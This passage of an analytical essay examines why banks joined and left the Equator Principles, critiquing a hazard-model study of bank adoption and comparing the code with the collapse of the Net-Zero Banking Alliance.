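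The public has much less information. The Equator Principles office does not verify the annual reports it publishes, and signatories may leave out anything that could be commercially sensitive for themselves or their clients. BankTrack reports that many project names never appear because signatories need the client's consent to publish them. Clients with controversial projects probably have the most reason to refuse.

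Public data on projects have improved somewhat. In 2021 the association published its own database of projects from 2020 onwards. BankTrack had already built one going back to 2014, because the official data were hard to search and older entries had disappeared from the website.

Penalties, like disclosure, are limited. In 2010 the signatories gave themselves the power to remove a member, but Wright notes that it covered only failure to report or to pay the annual fee, so they could not use it to remove a bank for lending badly.

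People who live beside a project often know the most about it, but they have no central body to hear their complaints about a bank. The mine's grievance mechanism deals only with the mine. If the IFC had also lent to it, the displaced families could have asked an independent body to examine whether the IFC had followed its own policies. In 2019 BankTrack joined a call from 79 organisations and partners for a central accountability mechanism under the Principles, which the association considered and then ruled out. Such a body would directly remedy decoupling, because it would bring out information that neither the bank nor its client had chosen to release. Banks do face a difficulty, since disclosing details of a client's loan may be illegal in some countries.

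### Whether talk becomes commitment

Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) argue in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* that signing without changing practice may be only a stage, rather than the stable arrangement the sceptical account describes. A bank can become bound by its own statements even if it did not mean them at first, much as mining managers could be bound by a published policy when critics quoted it back at them. They call this creeping commitment.

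Some of the record fits this view. Wright concludes that the code gave campaigners a yardstick for criticising banks, and CEDHA used it against ING. The reporting rules have also tightened, and since 2013 signatories have had to name projects where clients allow it. The code was extended to some corporate loans that year, which narrowed the kind of gap that Calyon had relied on. Barclays said that in 2006, years before the rules covered any corporate loans, it had applied the "spirit" of the code to 268 deals that were not project finance. The socialisation account predicts this kind of behaviour, though the figure is the bank's own.

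But most of this evidence concerns rules and reports, which would also change under lasting decoupling. A bank under pressure can add a paragraph to its policy without changing anything at the mine it finances. To distinguish lasting decoupling from gradually deepening commitment, researchers would have to follow the same banks over time and examine something costly to them, such as the conditions they attach to loans. If commitment deepens, a bank in its tenth year of membership should attach tougher conditions to comparable loans than it did in its second, including loans that no campaigner has noticed. If decoupling lasts, its reports will grow longer while the conditions stay the same. The better reporting that Weber and Acheta found among long-standing members can't distinguish between these explanations, because it concerns only reports and compares different banks.

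The idea of creeping commitment also needs a time limit. Without one, its defenders could answer every disappointing result by asking for a few more years. Chemical companies had been talking about Responsible Care since 1989, and in the data up to 2010 even compulsory certification had no detectable effect on their emissions.

A bank's public statements can bind it only if somebody reminds it of them. Wright observed that signatories faced considerable scrutiny in countries where BankTrack had members, while competitors elsewhere often did not. BankTrack's member organisations then came from thirteen countries, none of them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Thailand, where all the banks that joined in 2022 were based. Unless local campaigners, regulators or clients have since started holding these banks to their statements, commitment creep is less likely at the newer signatories than at a bank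 like ING.

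## What made individual banks join, and whether adoption ever tipped

Bankers' explanations for signing the Equator Principles are weak evidence of their motives, so Contreras and colleagues instead examined records of which banks had arranged loans together. If banks learn about the Principles from their lending partners, or sign to keep those partners, then banks that work closely with signatories should join sooner than similar banks that do not.

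The study's data come from DealScan, a commercial database of loans, and cover 761 lead arrangers that organised 3,845 project-finance loans between 2003 and 2014. Sixty of these banks signed the code in that period. Each of the 18,729 observations covers one pair of lead arrangers in one year, so a busy bank appears many times.

### Measuring ties between lenders

Suppose the lead arranger of the loan for our Peruvian copper mine has signed the code. Over the past five years it arranged 20 project loans, five of them with a bank that has not signed. Those five loans make up 25% of the signatory's total but only 10% of the other bank's, because the other bank arranged 50 loans in the same period.

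Contreras and colleagues call the first percentage peer pressure. The more often the signatory lends with the outsider, the more it gains if the outsider signs and shares the environmental checks. They call the second percentage susceptibility. An outsider that arranges many of its loans with a signatory learns how the checks work and could lose business if the signatory replaced it with another member. Both measures are zero if the partner has not signed. Neither measures whether one bank actually tried to persuade another.

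A third measure, controversial deals, shows whether the bank had financed at least one project on BankTrack's list of "dodgy deals" in the previous year. The list includes the Rapu-Rapu copper mine and the Dakota Access pipeline.

The study combines these measures in a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. Here the event is signing the code:

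λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁ × peer pressure + β₂ × susceptibility + β₃ × external pressure + β₄ × controls)

The left side is the hazard, the rate at which bank i joins in year t if it has not already joined. λ₀(t) is a baseline rate that all banks share and that can change from year to year. Each β measures how far a condition moves a bank's rate from the baseline. External pressure covers controversial deals, both alone and in combination with the bank's market share. The controls include the size of the project-finance market and the region where the bank has its headquarters. A bank still outside in 2014 counts as not having joined by then, and the model does not assume that it eventually will.

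Researchers usually report exp(β), the hazard ratio, which is the factor by which a condition multiplies the rate. If two of every hundred comparable outsiders join in a year, a hazard ratio of 1.5 raises that to three, and a ratio of 0.5 lowers it to one. These are the main estimates from the first of the study's four regressions:

| Condition | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Partner's dependence on the bank, per percentage point | 1.004 |
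| Extra effect per point if the partner has signed (peer pressure) | 1.015 |
| Bank's dependence on the partner, per percentage point | 0.895 |
| Extra effect per point if the partner has signed (susceptibility) | 1.047 |
| Controversial deal, for a bank of average market share | 1.672 |
| Change in that effect per extra point of market share | 0.628 |
| Market share, per point, for a bank with no controversial deal | 1.423 |

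### Peer pressure and the 33% headline

The study's best-known finding is that banks at the 90th percentile of peer pressure were 33% more likely to join than those at the 10th. Banks at these percentiles took part in 16.7% and 1.0% of their partner's loans, respectively. Compounding the ratio of 1.015 over the 15.7-point difference gives an increase of 26%. The ratio of 1.004, which applies whether or not the partner has signed, adds about 6%. Together, these rounded ratios give 34%, so the 33% figure almost certainly includes both effects.

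Only the 26% depends on the partner having signed. The rest reflects banks joining slightly sooner when any partner relied heavily on them, whether or not it had signed. At average levels of dependence, the partner's having signed made almost no difference (the hazard ratio was 1.056, statistically indistinguishable from one).

This effect is modest. If two of every hundred outsiders under weak pressure join in a year, fewer than three would join under strong pressure. An earlier version of the study, by Bos and colleagues, used data up to 2010 and counted ties through all kinds of syndicated loans. Its hazard ratio of 2.575 applies to a rise in the partner's dependence from zero to 100%, or slightly under 1.01 per percentage point. The paper states that a rise of three points makes joining 8% more likely, but that calculation uses the hazard ratio instead of its logarithm, and the correct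 figure is about 3%.

Taken at face value, the peer-pressure result favours the self-interest account, because the measure rises with the signatory's stake in the relationship and the signatory is the one that saves work if its partner joins. The partner's reason for agreeing is less clear. It might want to keep the signatory's business, or its staff might have come to accept the checks after several joint loans, as the socialisation account predicts.

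### Banks that depended on a signatory

Banks that made a larger share of their loans with a single partner had a lower estimated rate of joining, even if that partner had signed. Each extra percentage point of dependence multiplies the rate by 0.895 if the partner has not signed. If it has, the multiplier is 0.895 × 1.047 = 0.937, a fall of about 6% per point. With a partner that has signed, the rate falls by 58% between the 10th and 90th percentiles of dependence, from roughly 1% to 14% of the bank's loans. Both socialisation and self-interest predict the opposite, because a bank that did much of its lending with a signatory had more chance to absorb the norm and more business to lose by staying out.

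Contreras and colleagues still count this result as support for their hypothesis, because the susceptibility ratio of 1.047 is above one. They are right in the narrower sense that banks whose main partner had signed tended to join sooner. Among banks at the 90th percentile of dependence, those whose partner had signed joined at about 1.5 times the rate of those whose partner had not. However, depending more heavily on a signatory was not associated with joining sooner.

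Much of the fall probably occurs because the measure tends to be high for small lenders. A bank that has arranged only three loans shares at least a third of them with any partner it has. In the data, dependence on a partner is strongly associated with arranging few loans. Controlling for the number of loans instead of market share raises the combined ratio from 0.937 to 0.968. Banks with little project-finance business may have joined slowly because they had few loans over which to spread the cost of specialists and procedures. That explanation favours self-interest over socialisation, since small lenders can learn a norm as easily as large ones.

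Another explanation in the study is that a bank lending mostly with signatories may learn to do the checks, remain an acceptable partner and still decline to sign, which leaves it free to finance other projects without the checks. If so, the code changed the conduct of some banks that never joined, which is the reverse of decoupling. A membership count would then understate the code's reach. The support for this is thin, however, because it rests on two articles about how syndicates work, and nobody has compared the terms of these banks' loans with those of similar outsiders.

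### Controversial deals and large banks

For a bank with an average market share of about 0.5%, having financed a project on BankTrack's list is associated with a 67% higher rate of joining. The estimated effect shrinks as market share rises, to 5% at a share of 1.5% (1.672 × 0.628 = 1.05) and zero at about 1.6%, above which it is negative. Contreras and colleagues conclude that very large banks are immune to outside pressure. They suggest that these banks already have a good reputation and would lose more business by being selective.

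The code's history makes it hard to believe that large banks were immune to campaigns. Campaigners had targeted Citigroup and ABN Amro for years before the launch, and both banks helped to write the code. The study's data begin in 2003, and BankTrack did not exist until 2004, so the study misses the earlier campaigns that helped persuade some of the largest banks. The large banks that still had not joined were mostly ones that those campaigns had failed to persuade or had never targeted, so their later resistance shows little about how large banks in general respond.

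The estimate for smaller banks is also uncertain. When the study used only the 9,284 observations with data from banks' financial accounts, the ratio fell to between 1.25 and 1.37, depending on the measure of market share or activity. None of these estimates was statistically significant.

If the effect is real, it fits both self-interest and symbolic adoption. A bank that has just financed a notorious dam has a reputation to repair, and it can sign the code with or without changing how it lends. Socialisation explains the result less well, unless signing was a first concession that later led to a deeper commitment. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what conditions such banks attached to their loans after signing.

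### Influence, similarity and timing

Two banks that often lend together may both sign without either influencing the other. Suppose two such banks, both Dutch, finance the same kinds of mine, serve similar households and face the same campaign group. One signs in 2004, and the other signs two years later because its board takes longer to approve. In the data, the second bank appears to have followed the first.

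The study's controls only partly deal with this. It measures ties in the year before each observation, which does not help if both banks are responding to the same pressure at different speeds. It also controls for region, but it uses only eight regions, and half of the sixty signatories had their headquarters in one of them, Western Europe. A Dutch bank and an Italian bank therefore count as having the same background.

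Sinan Aral and Dylan Walker, whose work on social influence the study takes as a model, ran an experiment with an online application. They randomly chose which of a user's friends received messages about it, so similarity between friends could not explain the difference in uptake. Nobody can assign banks to sign at random, but a merger might come closest, because it can turn a bank's partner into a signatory for reasons unrelated to the bank itself.

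The study also controls for a bank's overall size, which is a weaker test. In the smaller sample, the part of the peer-pressure effect that depends on the partner having signed falls from 26% to 15%. It falls to about 10% when the study controls for total assets instead of market share. When it controls for equity, the effect is 6% and no longer statistically significant. Size itself has a much larger effect. Among banks without a controversial deal, one with twice the assets of another joined at about 1.5 times the rate. Most of the apparent influence may therefore reflect the tendency of large, similar banks to lend together and to sign. Partners could still have a small effect, and the study does not measure how many retail customers each bank had to lose.

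Evidence from another code also suggests that joiners already differed from other banks. *Self-regulation for responsible banking and ESG disclosure scores* examines the Principles for Responsible Banking, a United Nations code that covers more than project loans. It finds that signatories had higher environmental, social and governance scores than other banks both before and after joining. The gap came mainly from signatories' greater openness about these subjects before they signed.

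Contreras and colleagues also appear to have kept banks in their hazard model after the banks had joined. A hazard model should drop a bank once it joins, because it cannot join again. They mark a bank as an adopter in the year it signs and in every later year, and their main regressions include all 18,729 observations, although 3,524 of these concern banks already marked as adopters. The log-likelihood they report, a measure of fit that depends on the number of events, also suggests that these banks were kept in. It is about −29,960, but sixty events could not have taken it below about −600.

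If this reading is right, the estimates partly describe how signatories lend after joining. The study cites research that signatories tend to choose one another as partners. A bank might sign for its own reasons and then move closer to other members, and those new ties would appear in the model as a cause of its signature. The same could happen with controversial deals. Signatories had such a deal in 42% of observations, compared with 19% for other banks, but BankTrack has watched signatories closely since the code began, which may explain some of the gap.

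The study estimated the model on a random 90% of the observations and found that predictions for the remaining 10% looked similar. It presents this check as reassuring, but the check does not address any of the problems above. Most banks appear in many pairs and several years, so the same banks would have been in both groups.

### Twelve years without acceleration

If banks were copying one another, the number joining each year should have risen with membership until few likely members remained. If each bank was responding separately to some outside pressure, the fastest growth should have come at the start, when the most candidates were still outside. Contreras and colleagues give the yearly figures for their sample:

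| Year | Banks joining | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | 14 |
| 2004 | 4 | 18 |
| 2005 | 4 | 22 |
| 2006 | 6 | 28 |
| 2007 | 7 | 35 |
| 2008 | 5 | 40 |
| 2009 | 7 | 47 |
| 2010 | 3 | 50 |
| 2011 | 4 | 54 |
| 2012 | 1 | 55 |
| 2013 | 4 | 59 |
| 2014 | 1 | 60 |

Twenty-two banks joined in the first three years, 18 in the next three, 14 in the three after that and six in the last three. Adoptions rose slightly between 2004 and 2009, but the study is right that adoption gathered no lasting momentum. The pattern looks more like separate responses to a common pressure than a cascade. The ten founders had negotiated the text together and signed on the same day, so the burst in 2003 is not evidence of copying either.

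The sample leaves out another 17 institutions that signed in these years. Some always arranged loans alone, some dealt in bonds instead of loans, and others joined syndicates only as ordinary participants. Including them would probably make the early growth look faster. The Equator Principles activity report counts more than forty further adoptions in the three years after the launch, well above the study's 28 by the end of 2006, though other counts from the time are lower. Membership may therefore have grown rapidly from ten to about fifty before slowing. That could be a short cascade among the most likely candidates, or a group of similar banks getting board approval at different times.

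If adoption followed the norm life cycle, leading members should have been especially influential in drawing others in. The study tested this by comparing the influence of the 14 banks that joined in 2003 with that of later signatories. The peer-pressure ratios were almost identical, at 1.014 for the early group and 1.015 for the later one. When the study measured market position by number of loans, only the later signatories had a statistically significant effect. These results are evidence against the idea that other banks were following famous names, although a founder might also influence banks it never lends with.

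Errors in the data could hide some of the founders' influence. The list of adopters in Bos and colleagues omits WestLB and dates ABN Amro's adoption to 2009, although both were among the four banks that drafted the code. The later study includes both among its 14 early adopters, but its regional totals for 2003 match the earlier list exactly. The 2009 date comes from the official membership record (Equator Principles Association, *ABN Amro*, 2024) and probably refers to the bank formed after the old ABN Amro was broken up. If the later study used the same adoption dates, it counted both banks as non-adopters during the years when they might have influenced others most.

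Contreras and colleagues suggest that adoption lacked momentum because too few banks signed at the start, and they advise launching new codes with a larger group. This is plausible, since a larger group could reach the number of members at which more of the other firms find it worthwhile to join. But the claim can't be tested with their data, because the code launched only once and there is no larger or smaller launch to compare it with.

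### One third of which market?

Sixty of 761 lead arrangers is 8%, far below the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest norms among states tend to tip. A third would have been 254 banks. Even in 2022 the code had only 138 members, and some of those were export credit agencies or insurers rather than banks that arrange loans.

This denominator counts every lender equally. On average, each of the 761 helped arrange about eleven project loans in twelve years, but the Royal Bank of Scotland arranged 64 in 2008 alone. A bank that arranges one project loan in a decade has little reason to consider the code, so staying out hardly means it rejected the code. Equal counting makes more sense for states, since a small state's signature on a treaty has the same legal standing as a large one's.

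Measured by lending instead, the code began almost at the proposed tipping point and passed it within months. The ten founders already had about 30% of the market when they signed, and later estimates put the signatories' share above 80%. Later members added little lending, so this measure barely reflects most of the growth in membership.

Bos and colleagues rank the ten largest project lenders by year. None was marked as a signatory in 2003, compared with six in 2007 and seven in 2010. The seven accounted for 78% of the top ten's lending in 2010, based on the amounts in the paper's table, although its text gives 68%. Adding WestLB, which the table leaves unmarked, raises the share to 88%. The early rankings are much less reliable. The one for 2003 includes the IFC but not Citigroup, then the world's largest project-finance bank. The apparent jump therefore cannot be used to date a tipping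 point, though it fits the other evidence that most of the largest lenders had joined by 2010. Once they had joined, adoption was likely to slow whether or not they had copied one another.

The choice of denominator should depend on the question. The share of lending is the best measure of how many projects the code might affect. To find out whether adoption tipped, it would be better to look at how many of each bank's regular partners have signed. A bank in São Paulo may lose loans, or feel out of step, if most of its usual partners sign, but it loses nothing if a lender in Oslo that it has never worked with does. On this view, the industry has no single tipping point. Adoption could tip among European banks that lend together every month and never reach a bank in the Gulf that lends mainly with its neighbours.

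The 2019 study looks at one partner at a time, so it cannot show whether banks joined once a certain share of their partners had done so. The 2016 version comes closer, finding that each additional signatory among a bank's partners multiplied its rate of joining by 1.068. This is consistent with partners having a cumulative influence, but similar banks would also tend to share partners, which could produce the same pattern. An average effect also cannot show whether there was a point at which banks suddenly became much more likely to join.

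### The second wave

Adoption did speed up after the study's data end. The code had 78 members in June 2013, according to the Equator Principles Association's *20 years of Equator Principles* (2023), and 100 in November 2019, according to the campaign site Equator Banks Act, a gain of between three and four a year. Over the next three years it gained about twelve a year and reached 138. These net figures leave out members that joined and left in between, but that omission can't explain so large a change.

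If adoption tipped anywhere, Taiwan is a good candidate. Ten of the 14 institutions that joined in 2022 were Taiwanese, counting the Export-Import Bank of the Republic of China, Taiwan's export credit agency. That year's Equator Principles activity report lists 21 members from Taiwan. Taiwan has only a few dozen domestic banks, so probably more than a third of them had joined.

But the banks there were responding to government encouragement as well as to one another's example. In November 2017 Taiwan's government approved a Green Finance Action Plan that encouraged banks to adopt the Equator Principles, according to Global NAPs' *Taiwan*. The finance ministry later counted nine institutions with government investment among the signatories, according to Euroview's *9 state-backed banks adopt Equator Principles*. A bank whose regulator recommends the code, and whose owner may be the state,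 has reasons to sign that have little to do with its syndicate partners. State encouragement could have worked through self-interest, by making membership useful with regulators, or through socialisation, by defining what a respectable bank does. Either way, part of the code's fastest recent growth came with government backing.

The faster pace did not last. Four institutions joined in 2025, and by late October the Equator Principles news page listed only one new signatory for 2026.

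## Whether firms stay when political pressure turns

While the Equator Principles were spreading, banks had reason to sign whether they believed in the checks or only feared campaigners. In the early 2020s the incentives changed in the United States. Republican politicians began to suggest that joining environmental initiatives could breach antitrust rules, and Texas threatened to withhold state business from banks that shunned oil and gas. The norm should have survived this pressure if bankers had internalised it, but if they had followed it for advantage, they should have dropped it first where the advantage disappeared.

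### Four American banks leave the code

By 5 March 2024, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had disappeared from the list of signatories on the Equator Principles website. Citi had helped draft the code. The director of BankTrack called the departure "sudden, quiet and coordinated" in the Sierra Club's press release *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities*, although the timing alone does not prove that the banks acted together.

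Citi and Wells Fargo cited a restructuring of the organisation when Reuters asked them to explain their departure (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024). The organisation had replaced its association with a company two months earlier. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* adds that the rules for signatories had changed. Neither bank is reported to have said what was wrong with the new arrangements. The restructuring may have mattered mainly because it forced a decision. A bank can remain in an association for years by doing nothing, but a new legal structure gives its lawyers a reason to ask whether it should still belong.

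JPMorgan said that it had its own specialists and procedures, no longer needed to be a member, and was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals". Bank of America also stressed that it could make independent decisions about clients. A bank accused of colluding with its rivals would want to stress its independence, though none of the four banks mentioned politics.

All four promised that the Principles would continue to inform their work, which is a much weaker promise than the one they had given up. A signatory must refuse a project loan if the client will not comply. The four banks can now read the assessment of our Peruvian copper mine and lend even if the client will not comply. Wells Fargo said it would consider the Principles "where we deem appropriate". The banks also no longer have to publish annual reports under the code or undergo its independent reviews.

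That makes it hard to find out how they have lent since, and hardly any public evidence exists. The Sierra Club noted that Bank of America had dropped its explicit bans on financing coal and Arctic drilling. But the Equator Principles never contained such bans, so this shows the bank's general direction but not whether it still has mines properly checked.

Even detailed loan records might be hard to interpret. The British bank NatWest Group applied the Principles to 20 project-finance deals in the United States in 2025, up from 12 in 2024. If one of the four departed banks shared any of those loans, the loan agreement would probably include the Principles' conditions regardless of that bank's current view of them.

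### Who else left, and who joined

The four were among ten institutions that left voluntarily in 2024, up from five in 2023, according to Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network*. Four institutions joined in 2025, but one of them, Taiwan's Bank of Kaohsiung, had left by April 2026, about a year after signing. Nordea, a bank based in Helsinki, left that month.

There may have been other departures. UK Export Finance, the British export credit agency, counted 129 signatories besides itself in June 2025 (*UKEF's implementation of the Equator Principles*, 2025). Another institution joined in July, which would bring the total to 131, but only 126 remained after Nordea left. The Bank of Kaohsiung and Nordea account for two of the missing five. Mergers might explain the other three, or the agency's count might have been out of date.

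Nordea is a useful case because it faced no pressure at home from an official like the Texas attorney general. According to Nordea, environmental and social checks were by then "fully embedded" in its credit process, so it could maintain high standards without belonging to the code. If so, Nordea has reached the last stage of the norm life cycle, in which a firm follows the norm without needing membership to prompt it. But the bank's statement doesn't establish this, because a bank that was simply tired of the paperwork could say the same thing.

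Nordea also had little practical use for membership. It closed one project-finance deal in 2025 but still had to pay the fee and file a report. The Swiss bank UBS also closed just one that year but stayed, according to Equator Principles' *UBS Group AG (2025)*. UBS had inherited its membership from Credit Suisse, a founding signatory that it bought in 2023. Having few deals makes leaving easier, but staying takes so little money and work that a bank may not bother to leave.

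Two of the five institutions that joined between January 2025 and September 2026 are export credit agencies, one French and one Swedish. Public lenders do not compete for clients as JPMorgan does, and their governments may want them to belong. Their joining keeps the membership total up but does not show that private banks still find the code attractive.

### When refusing a client becomes a boycott

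Competition law generally lets a bank turn down a client for its own reasons, because the client can try another bank. But rival banks face legal risk if they agree to turn the client down together.

Suppose the company that owns our copper mine also owns coal mines. A bank that objects to coal can refuse the loan on its own. But if all fourteen banks in the syndicate agree not to lend until the company closes its coal mines, the company loses the protection of competition between lenders. A good motive doesn't restore that competition, though a court might weigh the agreement's benefits.

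Punishing a bank that does not go along raises the same problem. If a fifteenth bank offers to finance the company and the fourteen respond by excluding it from their future loans, they use their combined power to stop a rival from competing. Exclusion, the most obvious way for members to enforce a voluntary code, is therefore also one of the most legally risky. Ordinary syndicates are easier to defend because the banks jointly supply one large loan that few of them would make alone.

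The code's ban on collective boycotts is meant to keep signatories within this limit. Under the Equator Principles, contacts between signatories must not require them to discuss competitively sensitive information. Each bank is also to assume that any client can comply "with sufficient willingness and time to do so", which presents the code as a set of conditions anyone can meet rather than a list of companies nobody will finance.

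Individual banks can still refuse to finance a project. BankTrack's campaign statement *Equator Principles' failure to consider Papua LNG complaint reinforces need for accountability* (2026) reports that a fifth of the signatories have refused to finance a gas project in Papua New Guinea. The code allows this if each bank decided alone. The secretariat declined to investigate the campaigners' complaint about the project, so the signatories that do finance it have had little to fear from the organisation.

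A disclaimer does not necessarily protect a group from political attack. In its *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024), the Net-Zero Banking Alliance also told members to obey antitrust law, let each bank set its own targets and said the guidelines created no binding obligation. Critics still accused the alliance of coordinating a boycott of oil and gas companies. They could make membership expensive without winning in court, because an investigation costs money and a state can move its business to another bank.

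The best-documented investigation relied on a law about public contracts, not on antitrust law. *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (Knight, 2025) explains that a Texas statute barred state bodies from signing contracts with banks that boycotted the oil and gas sector. In 2023 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began reviewing whether JPMorgan and other banks were breaching it by belonging to the alliance. An antitrust case needs an agreement between firms, but a law like this one can penalise a bank that acts alone. Leaving an alliance therefore does not entirely remove the risk, unless officials treat membership as the main evidence of a boycott.

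### A faster cascade

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with 43 banks. Its members promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions linked to their lending to net zero by 2050, meaning that any remaining emissions would be balanced by removals from the atmosphere. By October 2024 it had 144 members, more than the Equator Principles have ever had. The Equator Principles took eighteen years to reach 126. If rapid adoption showed that a norm had taken hold, the alliance's norm should have been the stronger one.

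The Net-Zero Banking Alliance asked more of banks. According to the explanation of its rules that it published while still recruiting, members had to set targets for 2030 and 2050 consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The targets covered clients' emissions, including those from the use of clients' products where these were significant and measurable. A bank had 18 months to set its first targets and 36 months to cover all or most of nine sectors, including oil and gas, power generation and steel. It then had to report emissions every year and publish at least an outline of how it would meet the targets.

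GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* says that in 2022 JPMorgan, Bank of America and others reportedly threatened to leave over tougher enforcement of the targets, and that the alliance then clarified that it would add no new requirements. In April 2024, however, it expanded its requirements to cover the bonds and shares that banks sell for their clients.

### From the first exits to the final vote

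Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December, and Wells Fargo, Citi and Bank of America followed that month. Morgan Stanley left on 2 January 2025, and on 7 January JPMorgan became the last of the six largest US banks to leave, as Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) reported. Hours later, Paxton's office announced that it was closing its reviews of four of the six.

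Three of those four, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, had left the Equator Principles at least nine months earlier, while the reviews were under way, but the reviews continued. Texas officials were interested in the climate alliance, so leaving the Equator Principles was at most a precaution.

Most of the six gave no public reason for leaving the alliance, although they said their own climate commitments had not changed. Canada's largest banks left within weeks. The remaining members then loosened the rules, and the alliance announced the changes on 15 April 2025. GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that the guidelines now only recommend what they had previously said banks "shall" do. The goal also changed from limiting warming to 1.5°C to keeping it well below 2°C while striving for 1.5°C.

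The alliance's chair said 90% of members supported the changes, which he hoped would attract more banks. The Dutch bank Triodos left the same day because it found the new rules too weak. The alliance lost a committed member by loosening its rules, and it still did not keep the large banks that might have left because the rules were too strict. HSBC left in July, and UBS and Barclays had followed by August.

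Barclays explained its departure by saying that, with most of the big international banks gone, the alliance lacked "the membership to support our transition" (ESG Today, *Net Zero Banking Alliance Ceases Operations*, 2025). This is the threshold model in reverse, since each bank's departure makes membership less valuable to the next. But a bank that wanted to leave anyway could also find this explanation convenient.

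On 27 August 2025 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025) announced that it had paused its activities and begun a vote on replacing membership with published guidance. The result came on 3 October. A spokesperson quoted in AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) said that members had voted for the change and that the alliance would "cease operations immediately".

The alliance still had more than 120 members in April, and only a few banks, though large ones, reportedly left after that. The threshold model, in which every firm eventually leaves, therefore describes only part of what happened. Most of the remaining banks stayed until the vote, when enough of them preferred a document anyone could consult to a pledge that named them.

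The organisation has ended, but UNEP FI, the UN's finance initiative, still offers the guidance to banks in general on a web page, where it added papers on cement, aviation and shipping in early 2026. Banks can still learn from one another how to set a target, but they no longer have a deadline for setting one or a list on which others would notice they were missing.

### What became of the banks' own targets

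A bank could leave the alliance and keep its targets, as the six American banks said they would. The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, reviews 36 large banks each year. Its *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), published on 13 October, found that these banks had become less ambitious overall during the previous three years and that some had cancelled commitments, targets or policies. None of the banks assessed throughout that period had set a new 2030 target in 2026.

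The finding about new targets is weaker than it looks, because by 2026 a target for 2030 was only four years away and most of the banks already had one for oil and gas, electricity, cars and steel. Target-setting had peaked in 2022 and 2023, roughly when the alliance's rules would have produced a peak, since banks that joined at the launch in April 2021 faced a first deadline in October 2022 and a second in April 2024. This suggests that membership got banks to set targets, and that some of the later decline would have happened without any political pressure.

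The cancellations are better evidence of retreat. The review's headline findings describe the 36 banks as a group and do not name those that cancelled commitments, so they cannot show whether banks that left the alliance early retreated further than those that stayed to the end. That comparison would be the most useful test of whether banks had internalised their commitments. If targets also weakened at banks that had never left, the departures were part of a broader retreat.

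In the previous year's review, 95% of the banks' scores had not changed, and the banks that had moved had weakened their policies, some by replacing "commitment" with "ambition", according to *No major banks have yet committed to stop funding new oil, gas*, a news report reposted on e-mc2.gr. The average bank satisfied only 18% of the 77 indicators, or about 14 of them. If the 5% of scores that changed were all losses, the average bank would have dropped from about 18 indicators to 14, losing more than a fifth of those it had satisfied. Most of the unchanged scores would then be for indicators the banks had not satisfied in the first place.

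A researcher at the centre told LSE that banks' targets cover activities worth only 15–30% of their revenues. A bank could therefore keep every target and still expand its lending to oil companies through activities the targets don't cover.

### Why one body kept its members

At first the two bodies lost similar shares of their members. Ten members left the Equator Principles voluntarily in 2024, about 7% of the 138 it had at the end of 2022. The six American and six Canadian banks that left the alliance were about 8% of its 144 members. The alliance then lost HSBC, Barclays and UBS and dissolved itself, while the Equator Principles shrank slowly.

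The alliance's rules cost banks more than the Equator Principles do, which explains some of this. If our copper mine needs a second lining under its waste dam, the mining company pays for it and the bank still makes the loan. Now suppose the mine's electricity comes from a new gas-fired power station that wants a loan from the same bank. Under the Equator Principles, the station's owner must analyse cleaner alternatives and explain its choice, and the bank can then lend. Under the alliance's rules, the station's emissions would have counted towards the bank's own target for the power sector. To meet that target, the bank might have had to turn away another client or lend more to wind farms than it wanted to. The bank would have borne that cost, which would have grown as 2030 approached.

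The Equator Principles also make joint lending easier, because fourteen banks that accept the same checks can share one consultant's review and one set of contract terms. A bank's target for its total emissions does not help its lending partners in this way, so leaving the alliance did not make a bank harder to work with.

Public lenders add to this practical advantage. The code is based on the IFC's standards, which would remain in place without it, and export credit agencies from several countries have signed it. A commercial bank that lends alongside the IFC or one of these agencies will probably need the same documents anyway. The alliance was backed by the Paris climate agreement, but no government takes part in loan negotiations to make a bank meet its share of the Paris goal.

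The remaining difference is political exposure. The alliance's purpose was to change how much banks financed polluting industries, so oil-producing states could easily describe it as hostile. The Equator Principles apply to every sector and let banks finance oil fields that pass the checks. Related alliances elsewhere in finance also suffered, as ESG Today describes. The insurers' alliance closed in 2024, and the asset managers' alliance suspended its activities in early 2025. Insurers and asset managers do not bear the costs of a bank's lending targets, which suggests that the political attack on net-zero alliances mattered more than the details of any one alliance's rules.

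UBS is the cleanest comparison because it belonged to both bodies. It left the alliance in August 2025 but still reported under the Equator Principles for that year. Its size, home country and American business were the same in each case, so some difference between the two bodies must explain why it left only one, but the comparison can't show which difference was decisive.

The four American banks don't fit any of these explanations well. They left the cheaper, more useful and less controversial code first, then stayed in the alliance for at least another nine months. The restructuring may explain the timing, but their departure also suggests that the code's advantages matter less to the largest lenders. JPMorgan can do the checks itself, and few arrangers would exclude it from a loan because it had stopped paying a £7,500 fee.

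### Three predictions compared

The socialisation account predicted that a bank leaving the Equator Principles would keep its procedures and feel obliged to explain itself. The four American banks and Nordea all explained their exits and promised continuity. The norms do seem to retain some force if even banks that leave want people to think they still follow them. But the four American banks gave their reasons when a news agency asked, and such promises are easy to make. Most of the American banks left the alliance without even that much explanation.

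If banks act out of self-interest, they should leave where membership has become a liability, and that is roughly where they left. American banks led both exits. Self-interest can also explain why a bank would leave but keep the checks. In the earlier calculation, a bank with many branches gained US$10 million a year by signing and applying the code. Suppose membership now carries a 5% yearly chance of losing state business worth US$300 million. The expected loss is US$15 million a year, so the bank would be US$5 million a year worse off than if it had never signed.

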